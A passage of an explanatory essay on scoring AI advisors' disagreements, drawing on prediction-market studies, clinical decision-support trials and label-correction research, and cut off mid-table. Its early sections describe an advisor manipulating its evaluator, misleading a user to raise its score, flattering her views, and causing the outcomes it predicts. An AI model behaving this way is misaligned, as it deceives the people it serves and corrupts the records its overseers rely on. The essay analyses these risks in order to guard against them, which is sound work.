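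In Della Penna's example, a company hires a provider to migrate its software, using reports from the providers to help it choose. The chosen provider's pay then depends on evidence it can't change through its report, such as hidden tests, records of how the software ran, or a later audit.

The amount by which the actual label can deviate from an independent one is called leakage, or ε. For a yes/no label, it is the largest change in the probability of a "yes". Suppose the independent label has a 50% chance of being "yes". An honest advisor says 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. Another advisor says 50% + ε, and its report persuades the evaluator to answer "yes" that often. Its expected score is

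(½ + ε)(½ − ε) = 0.25 − ε²

so it gains ε². If ε is 10 percentage points, the gain is only 0.01.

The gain from influencing the label can be much larger in a record of disagreements, because a false label also damages the user's score. Suppose the advisor believes 50% and the manager says 80%. If the advisor can lower the probability of a "yes" label by 10 points and reports 40%, its expected score difference rises from 0.09 to 0.16. In general, pushing the label away from the user's number gains ε² + 2 × gap × ε, where ε is the change in the label's probability and the gap is the difference between the user's number and the advisor's actual belief.

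Della Penna proves that under any payment rule, leakage reduces the advantage of honest advice by at most 2Lε, where L is the largest amount by which the label can change the payment for a given report. Half of this can come from manipulating the evaluator and half from pandering to a bias it already has. Suppose a rule pays one point for matching a coin-toss label, so "yes" and "no" should earn the same. If the evaluator leans towards "yes" by 10 percentage points, "yes" earns 0.60 and "no" earns 0.40. The difference of 0.20 equals 2Lε, with L = 1 and ε = 0.10.

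Increasing the reward solves this only if leakage is small enough. Suppose honesty earns at least 0.30 more than any alternative under a clean label, and L is 1. If ε is 0.10, leakage can reduce that advantage by 0.20, to 0.10. Multiplying the reward by more than five would then guarantee honesty even if the advisor could gain 0.50 elsewhere by misleading the user. If ε is 0.20, leakage can remove 0.40, which is more than the whole advantage. No increase then guarantees honesty, because the reward for manipulation grows with the reward for honesty.

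Random audits work better. If a person or system that never saw the advisor's report settles a random share of the entries, leakage falls by that share. In the last example, with no outside gain, auditing just over a quarter of the entries would be enough. The advisor must not be able to influence which entries are audited.

A separate prompt is not enough to make the evaluator independent. The advisor can still influence the evaluator if the evaluator reads the advisor's report or a summary of it, or if the advisor can edit the grading rules. Della Penna also cites evidence that language models favour text they recognise as their own. For version 4.0, the manager can check the download page herself. For the claim about critical bugs, she should have someone else classify the bugs, using a definition the advisor can't change.

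She also has to watch for the advisor causing the outcomes it predicts, which an independent label can't detect. If the advisor also runs the company's test queue, it could predict that a release will be late and then delay it. The download page would correctly show a late release, and the advisor would get credit for a correct prediction.

### Measuring or training

If the manager uses the log only for measurement, its flaws may mislead her, but the advisor has no reason to look for them. If a developer uses the record as a training reward, training tries many behaviours and reinforces those that score well. It can therefore exploit a lenient evaluator even if the model never tries to deceive anyone. Choosing the best-scoring of many versions applies the same pressure more weakly.

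The score difference is a risky training reward for another reason. Suppose a release has a 50% chance, the advisor says 50%, and the manager would normally say 80%. If earlier conversations with the advisor have made her more optimistic and she says 90%, the advisor's expected score difference rises from 0.09 to 0.16, although its own forecast is no better. Training on that reward would favour advisors that mislead her. The advisor's own Brier score on a fixed list of claims is a safer reward because it doesn't depend on her forecasts. She can still use the score difference to measure the result of training, preferably on disagreements that the developer never used in training.

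### Agreeing in order to look competent

Gaming can also make an advisor too agreeable. Economists have long argued that experts may confirm what their clients already believe because agreement looks like competence. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) explains this with a client who has to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random from a jar of seven green balls and three blue ones. Her advisor is equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time).

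A perfect advisor says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. The chance that the advisor is perfect therefore rises from 50% to 58% if it says "green" and falls to 38% if it says "blue". After hearing "blue", the client should no longer pay anything for its advice on the next ball. An advisor that wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to say "green" even when it knows the ball is blue.

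The problem arises only if the client never sees the ball. If she sees it and the advice was right, the chance that the advisor is perfect is 67%, whichever colour it named. Recording outcomes therefore removes the reward for agreement in this example, but asking users to rate advice as soon as they receive it does not.

People may not reason this way, though. Bregolin and colleagues ran the jar experiment with 307 participants and computerised advisors. Demand for a second piece of advice did not depend on whether the first had matched the more likely colour, and about half the participants didn't change their opinion of the advisor's quality. Many were more likely to repeat their previous purchase if their last guess had been right, even though each round brought new advisors.

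People have no opinion about coloured balls to defend, so we can learn little from the experiment about a manager who has promised her board a date. Bregolin and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by Schoar and Sun (2024), in which people rated financial advice higher when it matched their existing views.

Even when q is hidden, an advisor may guess that a manager is optimistic and soften its forecast. Suppose it believes the release has a 50% chance of shipping, expects her to say 80% and reports 65%. If its belief is correct, its expected score difference falls by only a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.07. Its loss if the release ships shrinks from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer who worries more about embarrassing objections than about the average score might prefer the softened forecast.

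The manager can detect this habit from the log. If the advisor reports 65% against her 80% and half of those releases ship, the regression from her forty disagreements would give the advisor a weight of 2, so she should move twice as far as the advisor suggests, to 50%. The five candidate weights stop at 1, so she would have to add larger ones to see this. An advisor that is too cautious about everything can also get a weight above 1, so she should check whether its forecasts are just as cautious on claims where the two of them agree.

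## What happens when language models disagree with prediction markets?

The largest records of AI disagreement come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Researchers ask a language model for a probability, p, and use the market's price in place of the user's probability, q. Warnings stay in this record even when people heed them, because most of these events turn out the same way whether or not anyone listens to the model.

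### Reading a price as a probability

A typical contract pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance because traders who think the chance is higher have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, and those who think it is lower have a reason to bet against the event.

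A prediction market's price need not equal its traders' average belief. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a proof by Wolfers and Zitzewitz that, under a standard assumption about traders' attitudes to risk, the price equals their average belief weighted by each trader's budget. It also cites Manski's objection that if traders care only about expected profit, the price shows only a range in which the average belief lies.

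Suppose traders have equal budgets and each spends everything on the side they think is underpriced. If "yes" costs 60 cents, 60% of them must bet on "yes", since every 60 cents on "yes" needs 40 cents on "no" to fund the payout. Those traders all put the probability above 60% and the rest put it below, so the average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%.

The accuracy of the price is what matters for scoring, and prices are hard to beat. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared markets for seven cities with public weather forecasts and found that the market had a lower error than the best forecast at every hour. Few users know any subject well enough to make forecasts that accurate.

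Whether a model disagrees with the market can also depend on the exchange, because the same contract may trade at different prices. In the final weeks of the 2024 US presidential race, when Polymarket and Kalshi both listed the contract, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026).

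### TimeSeek

In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 yes/no markets from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people bet real money. They chose 30 markets from each of five topics, all of which settled after the latest training cutoff stated by any of the models' developers. Each model forecast every market at five points in the market's life, once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. Lee and colleagues withheld the market prices from the models, just as the manager hides q from her advisor.

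They report a Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive number means that the model beat the market, and −0.25 means that its Brier score was 25% worse. These are the results with web search for four of the ten models:

| Share of the market's life elapsed | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi-k2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.167 | +0.118 | +0.085 | −0.132 |
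| 25% | +0.059 | −0.022 | −0.095 | −0.401 |
| 50% | −0.136 | −0.311 | −0.344 | −0.955 |
| 75% | −0.165 | −0.579 | −0.595 | −1.018 |
| 99% | −0.829 | −0.942 | −0.960 | −1.334 |
| All five dates | −0.068 | −0.214 | −0.252 | −0.615 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, and none did just before it closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model that searches the web can find public information the price has missed. Later, the traders have usually found it too. (The ratio also makes the last date look worse than it is, because a market that is nearly certain and nearly always right has a Brier score close to zero.)

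Results also varied by topic. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the ten models overall, beat the market in sports (+0.29) and macroeconomics (+0.16) but lost to it in science and technology (−0.15), politics (−0.38) and finance (−0.61). All ten models lost to the market in politics and finance.

### The 303 disagreements

Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 points in 303 of 750 cases. Lee and colleagues sorted these by how close the price was to 50%.

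| Market price | Disagreements | Claude's win rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 of 129 forecasts | 80.9% | +0.476 |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 of 100 | 65.4% | +0.166 |
| 10% to 30%, or 70% to 90% | 102 of 267 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 of 254 | 19.8% | −0.720 |

The paper doesn't define a win, but it presumably means that Claude's forecast was closer to the outcome than the market price was. In that case, if prices between 40% and 60% were correct, neither side could win more than 60% of the time, so Claude's 80.9% win rate suggests that its forecasts reflected information that the prices didn't. The 65.4% win rate in the second row is harder to interpret, because Claude could have won up to 70% of the time against correct prices by mostly siding with the favourite.

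Claude lost most of the cases in the last row, but a forecast more than 20 points away from a near-certain price has to give the unlikely outcome a higher chance than the market does. If the prices had been right, Claude would have won less than 10% of these cases, and it won about twice that.

To see roughly how much weight this implies for Claude's forecasts, suppose the market gave the unlikely outcome a 5% chance every time. Claude's skill score would then be consistent with a forecast of about 59%, while the outcome happened about 20% of the time. Adopting Claude's forecast would have been a bad mistake, but moving about a quarter of the way from the market's forecast towards Claude's would have been right.

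These results are tentative. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals and call their results descriptive. If the 68 cases in the first row were independent, the 95% interval for the win rate would run from about 72% to 90%. But each market can appear up to five times, so the 68 cases could come from as few as 14 markets. With only 14 independent results, the lower end of the interval would be about 60%, the highest win rate expected if the market prices were correct. The 16 wins in the last row could come from as few as four markets with surprising outcomes. Lee and colleagues also report this breakdown only for the strongest of their ten models, which probably makes disagreeing with the market look more successful than it would for a typical model.

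Web search can also reveal outcomes to models being tested on settled questions, even with date filters. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches with date filters after the questions had settled. For up to 92% of the questions, the later results all but stated the outcome.

TimeSeek also relied on date filters, which may have let outcomes leak into the search results. Claude's early lead depended on search. Without search, its skill score at the opening was about −0.02. But leaked outcomes should also have helped Claude near the close, where it did badly. GPT-5.2 did better at the opening without search (+0.125) than with it, so leaks can't explain every early lead.

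### Why a less accurate forecaster can deserve weight

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, a system built on OpenAI's o3 model from 2025. Several agents search the news and forecast separately, and a supervisor agent then investigates where they disagree. On 1,610 questions from actively traded markets, the system's average Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But the best blend of the two gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

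The manager's forty disagreements followed the same pattern. The equation from that example, solved for the weight, is:

w = ½ + average score difference / (2 × average squared gap)

The system's average score difference was −0.015. With a weight of 0.33, the average squared gap must be about 0.045, a typical disagreement of 21 points. A forecaster gets a positive weight if its deficit is smaller than the average squared gap, and 0.015 is well below 0.045. By the same formula, blending should improve on the price by w² × 0.045, or about 0.005, which is the improvement Alur and colleagues found.

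Blending works because some of the errors cancel. Suppose the market is typically 10 points away from the true probability and the model 15 points, and their errors are unrelated. The best weight on the model is then 10² / (10² + 15²), or 0.31, and the blend is typically 8.3 points off. If the model tends to make the same mistakes as the market, less of the error cancels. In this example, the best weight on the model falls to zero once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.67.

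*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) combined a standard statistical football model with bookmakers' final odds for 2,660 matches in Italy's top league. The model's Brier score was only 2.5% worse than that of the odds, but the combination scored exactly the same as the odds alone. The AIA Forecaster was 14% worse than its market, yet combining its forecasts with the market's improved on the market alone. So a user can't judge whether an advisor deserves weight from how much worse it scores than the market.

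Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found the same pattern among models. He asked 15 models, without web search, to forecast questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Some questions had settled before a model's training ended, so he also kept a set of 94 that settled after all the training cutoffs. On those, the simple average of the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than forecasting 50% every time. A regression that learned a weight for each model scored 0.241. It tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were unlike the others', and the weights were almost unrelated to accuracy. Nine models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the combined forecast.

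Douven compared the accuracy of the models and the market but did not test a blend of the two. The models were fairly recent and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but without current news they were much less accurate than the market. Each model's Brier score was 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's, even when he used the market price from the date the model's training data ended.

The weight also depends on the market. On 76 questions from an easier benchmark, the AIA Forecaster had a better Brier score than the market price (0.075 versus 0.097) and received a weight of 0.87, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.00. On the actively traded markets, it was closer to the outcome than the price on 77% of questions but had a worse Brier score, so counting wins would have picked the wrong forecaster.

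### Newer models

TimeSeek and the AIA Forecaster used models that their developers have since replaced. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) included some newer models. It analysed 94,453 forecasts by 18 models on Kalshi and Polymarket events to find out when a forecaster can make money from its disagreements with the market.

One of their strategies buys contracts in proportion to p − q, or bets against the event when the difference is negative. Each bet earns (p − q)(y − q) before costs, and the sum of these earnings is the numerator of the regression formula for the weight. The strategy therefore makes money overall, before costs, exactly when the regression gives the model's forecasts a positive weight, even if the market price is more accurate.

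The table gives score differences and squared gaps as percentages of the money staked. The last column applies the weight formula to them.

| Model | Score difference (95% interval) | Squared gap | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 (3.2 to 22.0) | 16.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 (1.0 to 21.7) | 15.9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 (2.4 to 21.1) | 27.2 | 0.72 |
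| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 (−29.6 to −0.4) | 32.2 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6 (−26.3 to −5.6) | 22.9 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market price with both prompts. With prompt B, it still made a simulated return of 16.8%, because its disagreements with the price contained some information. The first three models were slightly more accurate than the price. Claude Fable 5's average advantage in Brier score was about 0.004. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect any advantage over a busy market to be small, around 0.01 to 0.03, because prices there are already close to calibrated.

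These high weights probably don't apply to a blind p. In the same paper, a Claude Opus model stayed within 15 points of the price in 89% of its forecasts. In TimeSeek, where the models couldn't see prices, Claude Opus 4.5 was more than 20 points away from the price in 40% of cases. Gu and colleagues' models had probably seen the prices. If so, the weights measure how well the models corrected a number they already knew. The table also shows only top performers among the 18 models, and one of the authors works for Kalshi.

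Showing a model the market price can help its forecasts. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets where people bet on which words executives will use in calls with investors. Asking the model to treat the market's probability as a baseline and evaluate it improved the model's calibration, and combining the model's forecast with the market's probability improved the forecasts further. But showing the price makes the model's record harder to interpret, because a model that simply repeats the price gets the same score as the market.

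In a more recent test, Tao and colleagues collected 150 questions that opened on 14 September 2026, removed any search results that showed the market's price, and scored the models' forecasts on the 144 questions that had settled. All the models they tested, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were less accurate than the market. A blend that gave 20% of the weight to a model and the rest to the market was also slightly less accurate than the market alone.

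This seems to conflict with TimeSeek, since Tao and colleagues left out markets with prices below 10% or above 90%, where models do worst. One possible explanation is that all of their markets were due to close within two weeks. Another is that their saved search results could not reveal the outcome. The experiment doesn't test the two explanations separately.

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the evidence they received. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models. In the cases where the market most outperformed the model, Tao and colleagues attribute almost three times as much of the gap to public information the model never received as to information it misread. A user whose advisor keeps forecasting worse than she does should check what information it can access before she replaces it.

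A newer model may not be better on her topic either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without giving them search results or prices. On questions from after the training cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 in geopolitics, its best topic apart from a finance category with only 14 questions. Geopolitics was the worst topic for its successor, Opus 4.6, at 0.229. Some of the reversal may be luck, since there were only 34 geopolitics questions. The study also compares the models with the base rate of "yes" outcomes, not with market prices. Still, the reversal is a reason to replay the log for each topic after an update.

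### From a market to one user

A market price of 50% suggests that many people have looked for a decisive answer and none has found one. A manager who says 50% may not have looked yet, so an advisor that searches for ten minutes could help her more than it would help the market. But she may also know something no web search will reveal, such as that the lead engineer resigned this morning. An advisor's record against markets can't show which of these effects is larger.

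They are still a better starting point than treating every disagreement alike. The models' disagreements with markets did best when the price was near 50% and the market had just opened, and worst when the price was nearly certain and the market was about to close. The manager could reflect this in how she spreads probability across the five candidate weights for her log. For a new question she is unsure about, she could start with more of the probability on weights of 0.5 and above. For a release due tomorrow that she puts at 97%, she could start with most of it on 0 and 0.25, which would still let a strong objection lower her forecast by a few points.

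The differences between topics are less useful to her because no one runs a market on her releases. Claude's good results in sports and poor ones in finance mainly show that she shouldn't use a weight from one topic in another without checking it.

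## What happens when AI systems disagree with professionals?

Prediction markets pay out on events that everyone can check, but professionals often make judgements that are harder to settle, such as whether a summary is accurate or a prescription is sensible. When an AI system contradicts them, somebody has to decide who was right, and the track record can be no more reliable than that person's judgement.

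### Disputed labels

Data labelling is the easiest case because the evidence doesn't change and people can re-examine it. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took 160 examples from each of four datasets that researchers use to test language models. Each example has a source text, a second text, and a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. Four models, including GPT-4, relabelled every example using several prompts, and the team averaged their token probabilities to get a joint answer. When that answer contradicted the original label, two experts labelled the example again without seeing either one.

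| Dataset | Task | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Disagreements the models won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

These percentages work out to 84 wins in 182 disagreements, or 46%. The models lost 14 more than they won, so they were about two percentage points less accurate than the labels over all 640 examples. A team that accepted every correction would have made the data slightly worse.

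Accepting only the models' confident disagreements would have worked better. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Nahum and colleagues also flipped disputed labels in training data. At high confidence thresholds, this improved the models they trained by up to 4%, while flipping the same number of labels at random brought no such gain.

This early result comes from models that developers have since replaced. The two experts also co-wrote the paper, so they had a reason to hope for label errors. Hiding which answer came from the models protects against that bias only if the experts can't guess. In MNBM, only about 11% of the examples were labelled "consistent", so most of the models' objections there must have been that a summary marked "inconsistent" was fine. Someone who knew the data could often have guessed which answer was the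 models'.

A fifth dataset, SummEval, avoids this problem because other researchers had already collected ratings of its summaries from both crowd workers and experts. There too, the more confidently the models contradicted the crowd, the more likely they were to be closer to the experts.

### When the label has no right answer

The two experts initially agreed on only 76% of the examples they re-marked. After discussion they agreed on 93%, so some of the wins and losses depended on how they settled their disagreements.

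*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) found that texts that divide people also tend to divide language models. Thirteen models, three PhD students and a group of crowd workers used the same written rules to classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed among themselves mostly on texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague rule raised agreement among the people and between the people and the models.

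The three students were the authors. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write the rules, which may have made them easier for models to follow. The main findings held for three studies that came with their own detailed rules. But similar rates of agreement don't prove similar accuracy, because people and models can misread a text in the same way.

If two parties disagree because a claim is ambiguous, the result is weak evidence about either one's judgement. Before the manager logs "version 4.0 has shipped", she could ask several models whether a release to half her customers would count. If their answers differ, she should rewrite the claim. Nakamura and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review and which rules to improve.

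### Breast screening in Germany

Some medical disagreements can be checked against a firmer outcome, such as a biopsy result. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and for 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used AI-supported software.

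The radiologist judged the images first. If she saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the examination as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the region and prompted her to reconsider.

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious and got an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Screening site recalled the woman for more tests | 541 |
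| Tests led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a diagnosis, while the rate among all the women in the AI group was about one in 156. Recalls that followed an alert found cancer 38% of the time, compared with 14.5% for all recalls in the group. An advisor that is wrong in most disagreements can still be worth consulting if missing a problem does far more harm than checking again.

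In other disagreements, the AI tagged an examination as normal but the radiologists still sent it to a consensus conference. This happened with 8,032 examinations, and 20 of those women, about one in 400, turned out to have cancer. A single win rate for this system would hide the difference between how often its warnings were right and how often its reassurances were.

The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. An accepted alert can lead to more tests, so the dismissed alerts are the ones without a known outcome, unlike with the manager's plans, where the heeded warnings lacked one. Anywhere from none to all of the rejected alerts could have been cancers, so between 9% and 61% of all the alerts could have been right. The true figure is probably near the lower end, because radiologists rejected these alerts after a second look, but that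 assumes the second look was reliable. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate these cases after two to three years of follow-up.

Even a biopsy doesn't show whether an alert helped the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that in some women would never become dangerous, so finding it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

The record has other limits as a guide to the AI's judgement. The software gave each examination a score between 0 and 1, but radiologists saw only whether the score crossed the alert threshold, so readers can't tell from the published counts whether higher scores were more reliable. The developer also updated the AI models three times during the study. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the system.

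### Warnings that nobody heard

Researchers can find out what happens after an unheeded warning without waiting years, by running an AI system on old mammograms and checking which women later developed cancer. The AI's warnings couldn't have changed these outcomes because nobody acted on them at the time.

The most useful cases are interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear screening result and the next screening. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 British cases, in which the AI flagged 152 of 379 interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 25% of the interval cancers.

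These percentages mean little without the number of false alarms, because a system that flagged every mammogram would catch every cancer. Google's system raised slightly more false alarms than the first radiologist, correctly clearing 94.3% of women without cancer compared with the radiologist's 95.2%.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* ranked more than a million Norwegian examinations by the AI's score. The top 1% contained 8.1% of the interval cancers, about eight times as many as a random 1% would. The top 10% contained 38%, about four times as many as expected by chance. As with the disputed labels, the strongest warnings were the most informative. But the study didn't check whether the AI had marked the place where the cancer later appeared, so some of the AI's apparent successes may have been warnings about healthy tissue.

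These studies used different systems and thresholds from the German study, so their rates can't replace the missing data on its 1,156 rejected alerts. The studies do show that a hospital with stored images and later diagnoses can build a track record for an AI system before any doctor relies on it.

### Red alerts in Nairobi

Primary care involves more kinds of decisions than screening does, and its outcomes are harder to judge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o for Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern or red for serious concern. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can leave their decision unchanged.

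The study covered 39,849 visits. Penda randomly chose half its clinicians to see the alerts, while for the other half the software recorded its alerts without showing them. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had seen the alerts. The table shows how often these reviewers found a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the last alert.

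| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Visits that ended in red were twice as likely to contain a treatment error as visits that ended in green, but the colour barely predicted errors in testing. A clinic could reasonably take the tool's objections to treatments seriously and ignore its objections to tests, but it would need a separate score for each to know this.

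The silent alerts are especially useful because they can't influence the clinician, so the error stays in the notes for the physicians to find. If clinicians fix the problem behind a red alert that they see, the final colour usually changes and the warning drops out of the "red" column.

The physicians' ratings weren't very reliable, though. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only slightly more often than chance (kappa was 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also saw only the notes, and clinicians who saw the alerts wrote longer notes.

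The measured benefit also depended on the judge. The physicians found 12.7% fewer treatment errors in visits with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1, using the same criteria, found 21.5% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be because a language model had also assessed the notes as the clinicians wrote them. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

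Penda's staff filed seven safety reports about patients whose clinicians had access to the alerts. In three of these, following the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One concerned an infant who died after several red alerts, but the clinician may never have seen them because the software didn't display red alerts reliably at the time. Staff file reports when something goes wrong, so cases where a clinician correctly ignored a bad alert go unreported, and the reports can't show how often the alerts that clinicians didn't follow were right.

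### Good advice without a measurable benefit

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial that measured outcomes for 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

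An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and didn't follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 716 cases.

Clinicians dismissed only 232 alerts, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions must have involved following the advice in full or in part. The totals don't show how often clinicians were wrong when they rejected an alert outright.

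The panel's high rating can be correct even though the trial found no clear benefit. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, which leaves little room for improvement and makes any improvement hard to detect. The trial's estimate ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A company that tried to judge an advisor by whether it prevented rare disasters would have the same difficulty, even with thousands of entries in its log.

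### The same care plans, judged twice

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the patient independently, and later compared the two versions of the plan. In the 491 visits used for this comparison, the physician didn't know which version came first.

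Academic physicians who reviewed some of the cases from written notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The model's advice had mixed effects on laboratory testing. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, even if no one had ordered them. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative. But it also led them to add urinary tract infection and anaemia tests that came back negative, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases they detected.

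A likely explanation is that the model improved the notes more than the decisions. Someone who reads only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to ask. The physicians in the first Nairobi study also worked from notes, so its estimate of the tool's benefit may be too high. A manager would have a similar problem if she asked a colleague to grade project plans that her advisor had helped write.

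The Kano study also graded advice that health workers ignored, by comparing the model's recommendations, an average of 3.75 per patient, with the physician's own plan. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

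This still treats the physician's plan as the standard, though the physician may be wrong. But the model's advice never affected the patients' treatment, so the study could compare both plans without putting anyone at risk.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters have an easier task, because ignoring a model doesn't change the weather. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strength of each storm up to five days ahead, and publishes a verification report after the season. For each forecast, it measures the distance between the storm's predicted and actual positions. It does the same for the computer models its forecasters use, comparing them on the same storms at the same times.

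Forecasters consult the models before issuing the official forecast, much as the manager reads her advisor's reasons before logging her final probability. The comparison therefore shows whether the forecasters improve on the models, not how well they would do alone. The center also reconstructs each storm's track itself, but the measurements it uses from satellites, aircraft and other sources leave little room to favour one forecast.

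The same comparison can include AI models, but one good season would be limited evidence of a model's accuracy. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, and the many forecasts for a single storm tend to share errors.

### Which of these records could set a weight?

| Case | Who or what judged the outcome | Did the record grade confidence? | What happened to dismissed objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
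| Disputed labels | Two authors, without seeing the answers | Yes | Experts re-marked all of them |
| German screening | Further tests and biopsies | No | Follow-up has yet to report |
| Nairobi, first study | Physicians reading notes | Three colours | Physicians reviewed a sample of visits |
| Nairobi, trial | Expert panel for alerts, patient outcomes for the tool | No, the panel saw only red alerts | The panel reviewed 232 |
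| Kano clinics | On-site physicians, laboratory tests and academic reviewers | No | Researchers compared them with the physician's plan |
| Hurricanes | The storm's reconstructed track | Mostly distances, with some probabilities | The center scores them like any other forecast |

Only the hurricane record scores forecasts from both sides on the same scale. In the others, the professional gave a label, a decision or a plan without a probability, so nobody can calculate a score difference. A user can still learn how often a certain kind of warning was right, as with the red alerts about treatment. She would then know when to take a second look, but not how much to revise a confident opinion of her own.

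Following up a small random sample of dismissed warnings would make the German record much more informative. Suppose the screening programme had offered further tests to a random tenth of the women whose alerts radiologists rejected (about 116 women) and found cancer in six. The 95% interval for the cancer rate among rejected alerts would run from about 2% to 11%. The share of all alerts that pointed to a cancer would then be between 10% and 15%, instead of between 9% and 61%.

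## Do people give disagreement the weight its record supports?

People usually do not. In experiments, they tend to keep their own answer too often when an AI system contradicts them, and they are poor at telling its good objections from its bad ones. Seeing outcomes helps, and so does handing the dispute to somebody else.

### Why agreement can pass for competence

Most users have no scored record to consult, so they judge an advisor by other signs, such as how often it agrees with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how much people rely on agreement in nine experiments with 360 people. Participants judged which of two boxes held more dots, or when a historical event took place. They answered, received advice from a computer-generated advisor, and answered again. After practice with two advisors, they chose which one to hear from.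 In three of the experiments, they learned the correct answer after each practice question.

| Share of choices that went to | Dots, no outcomes | Dates, no outcomes | Dates, with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
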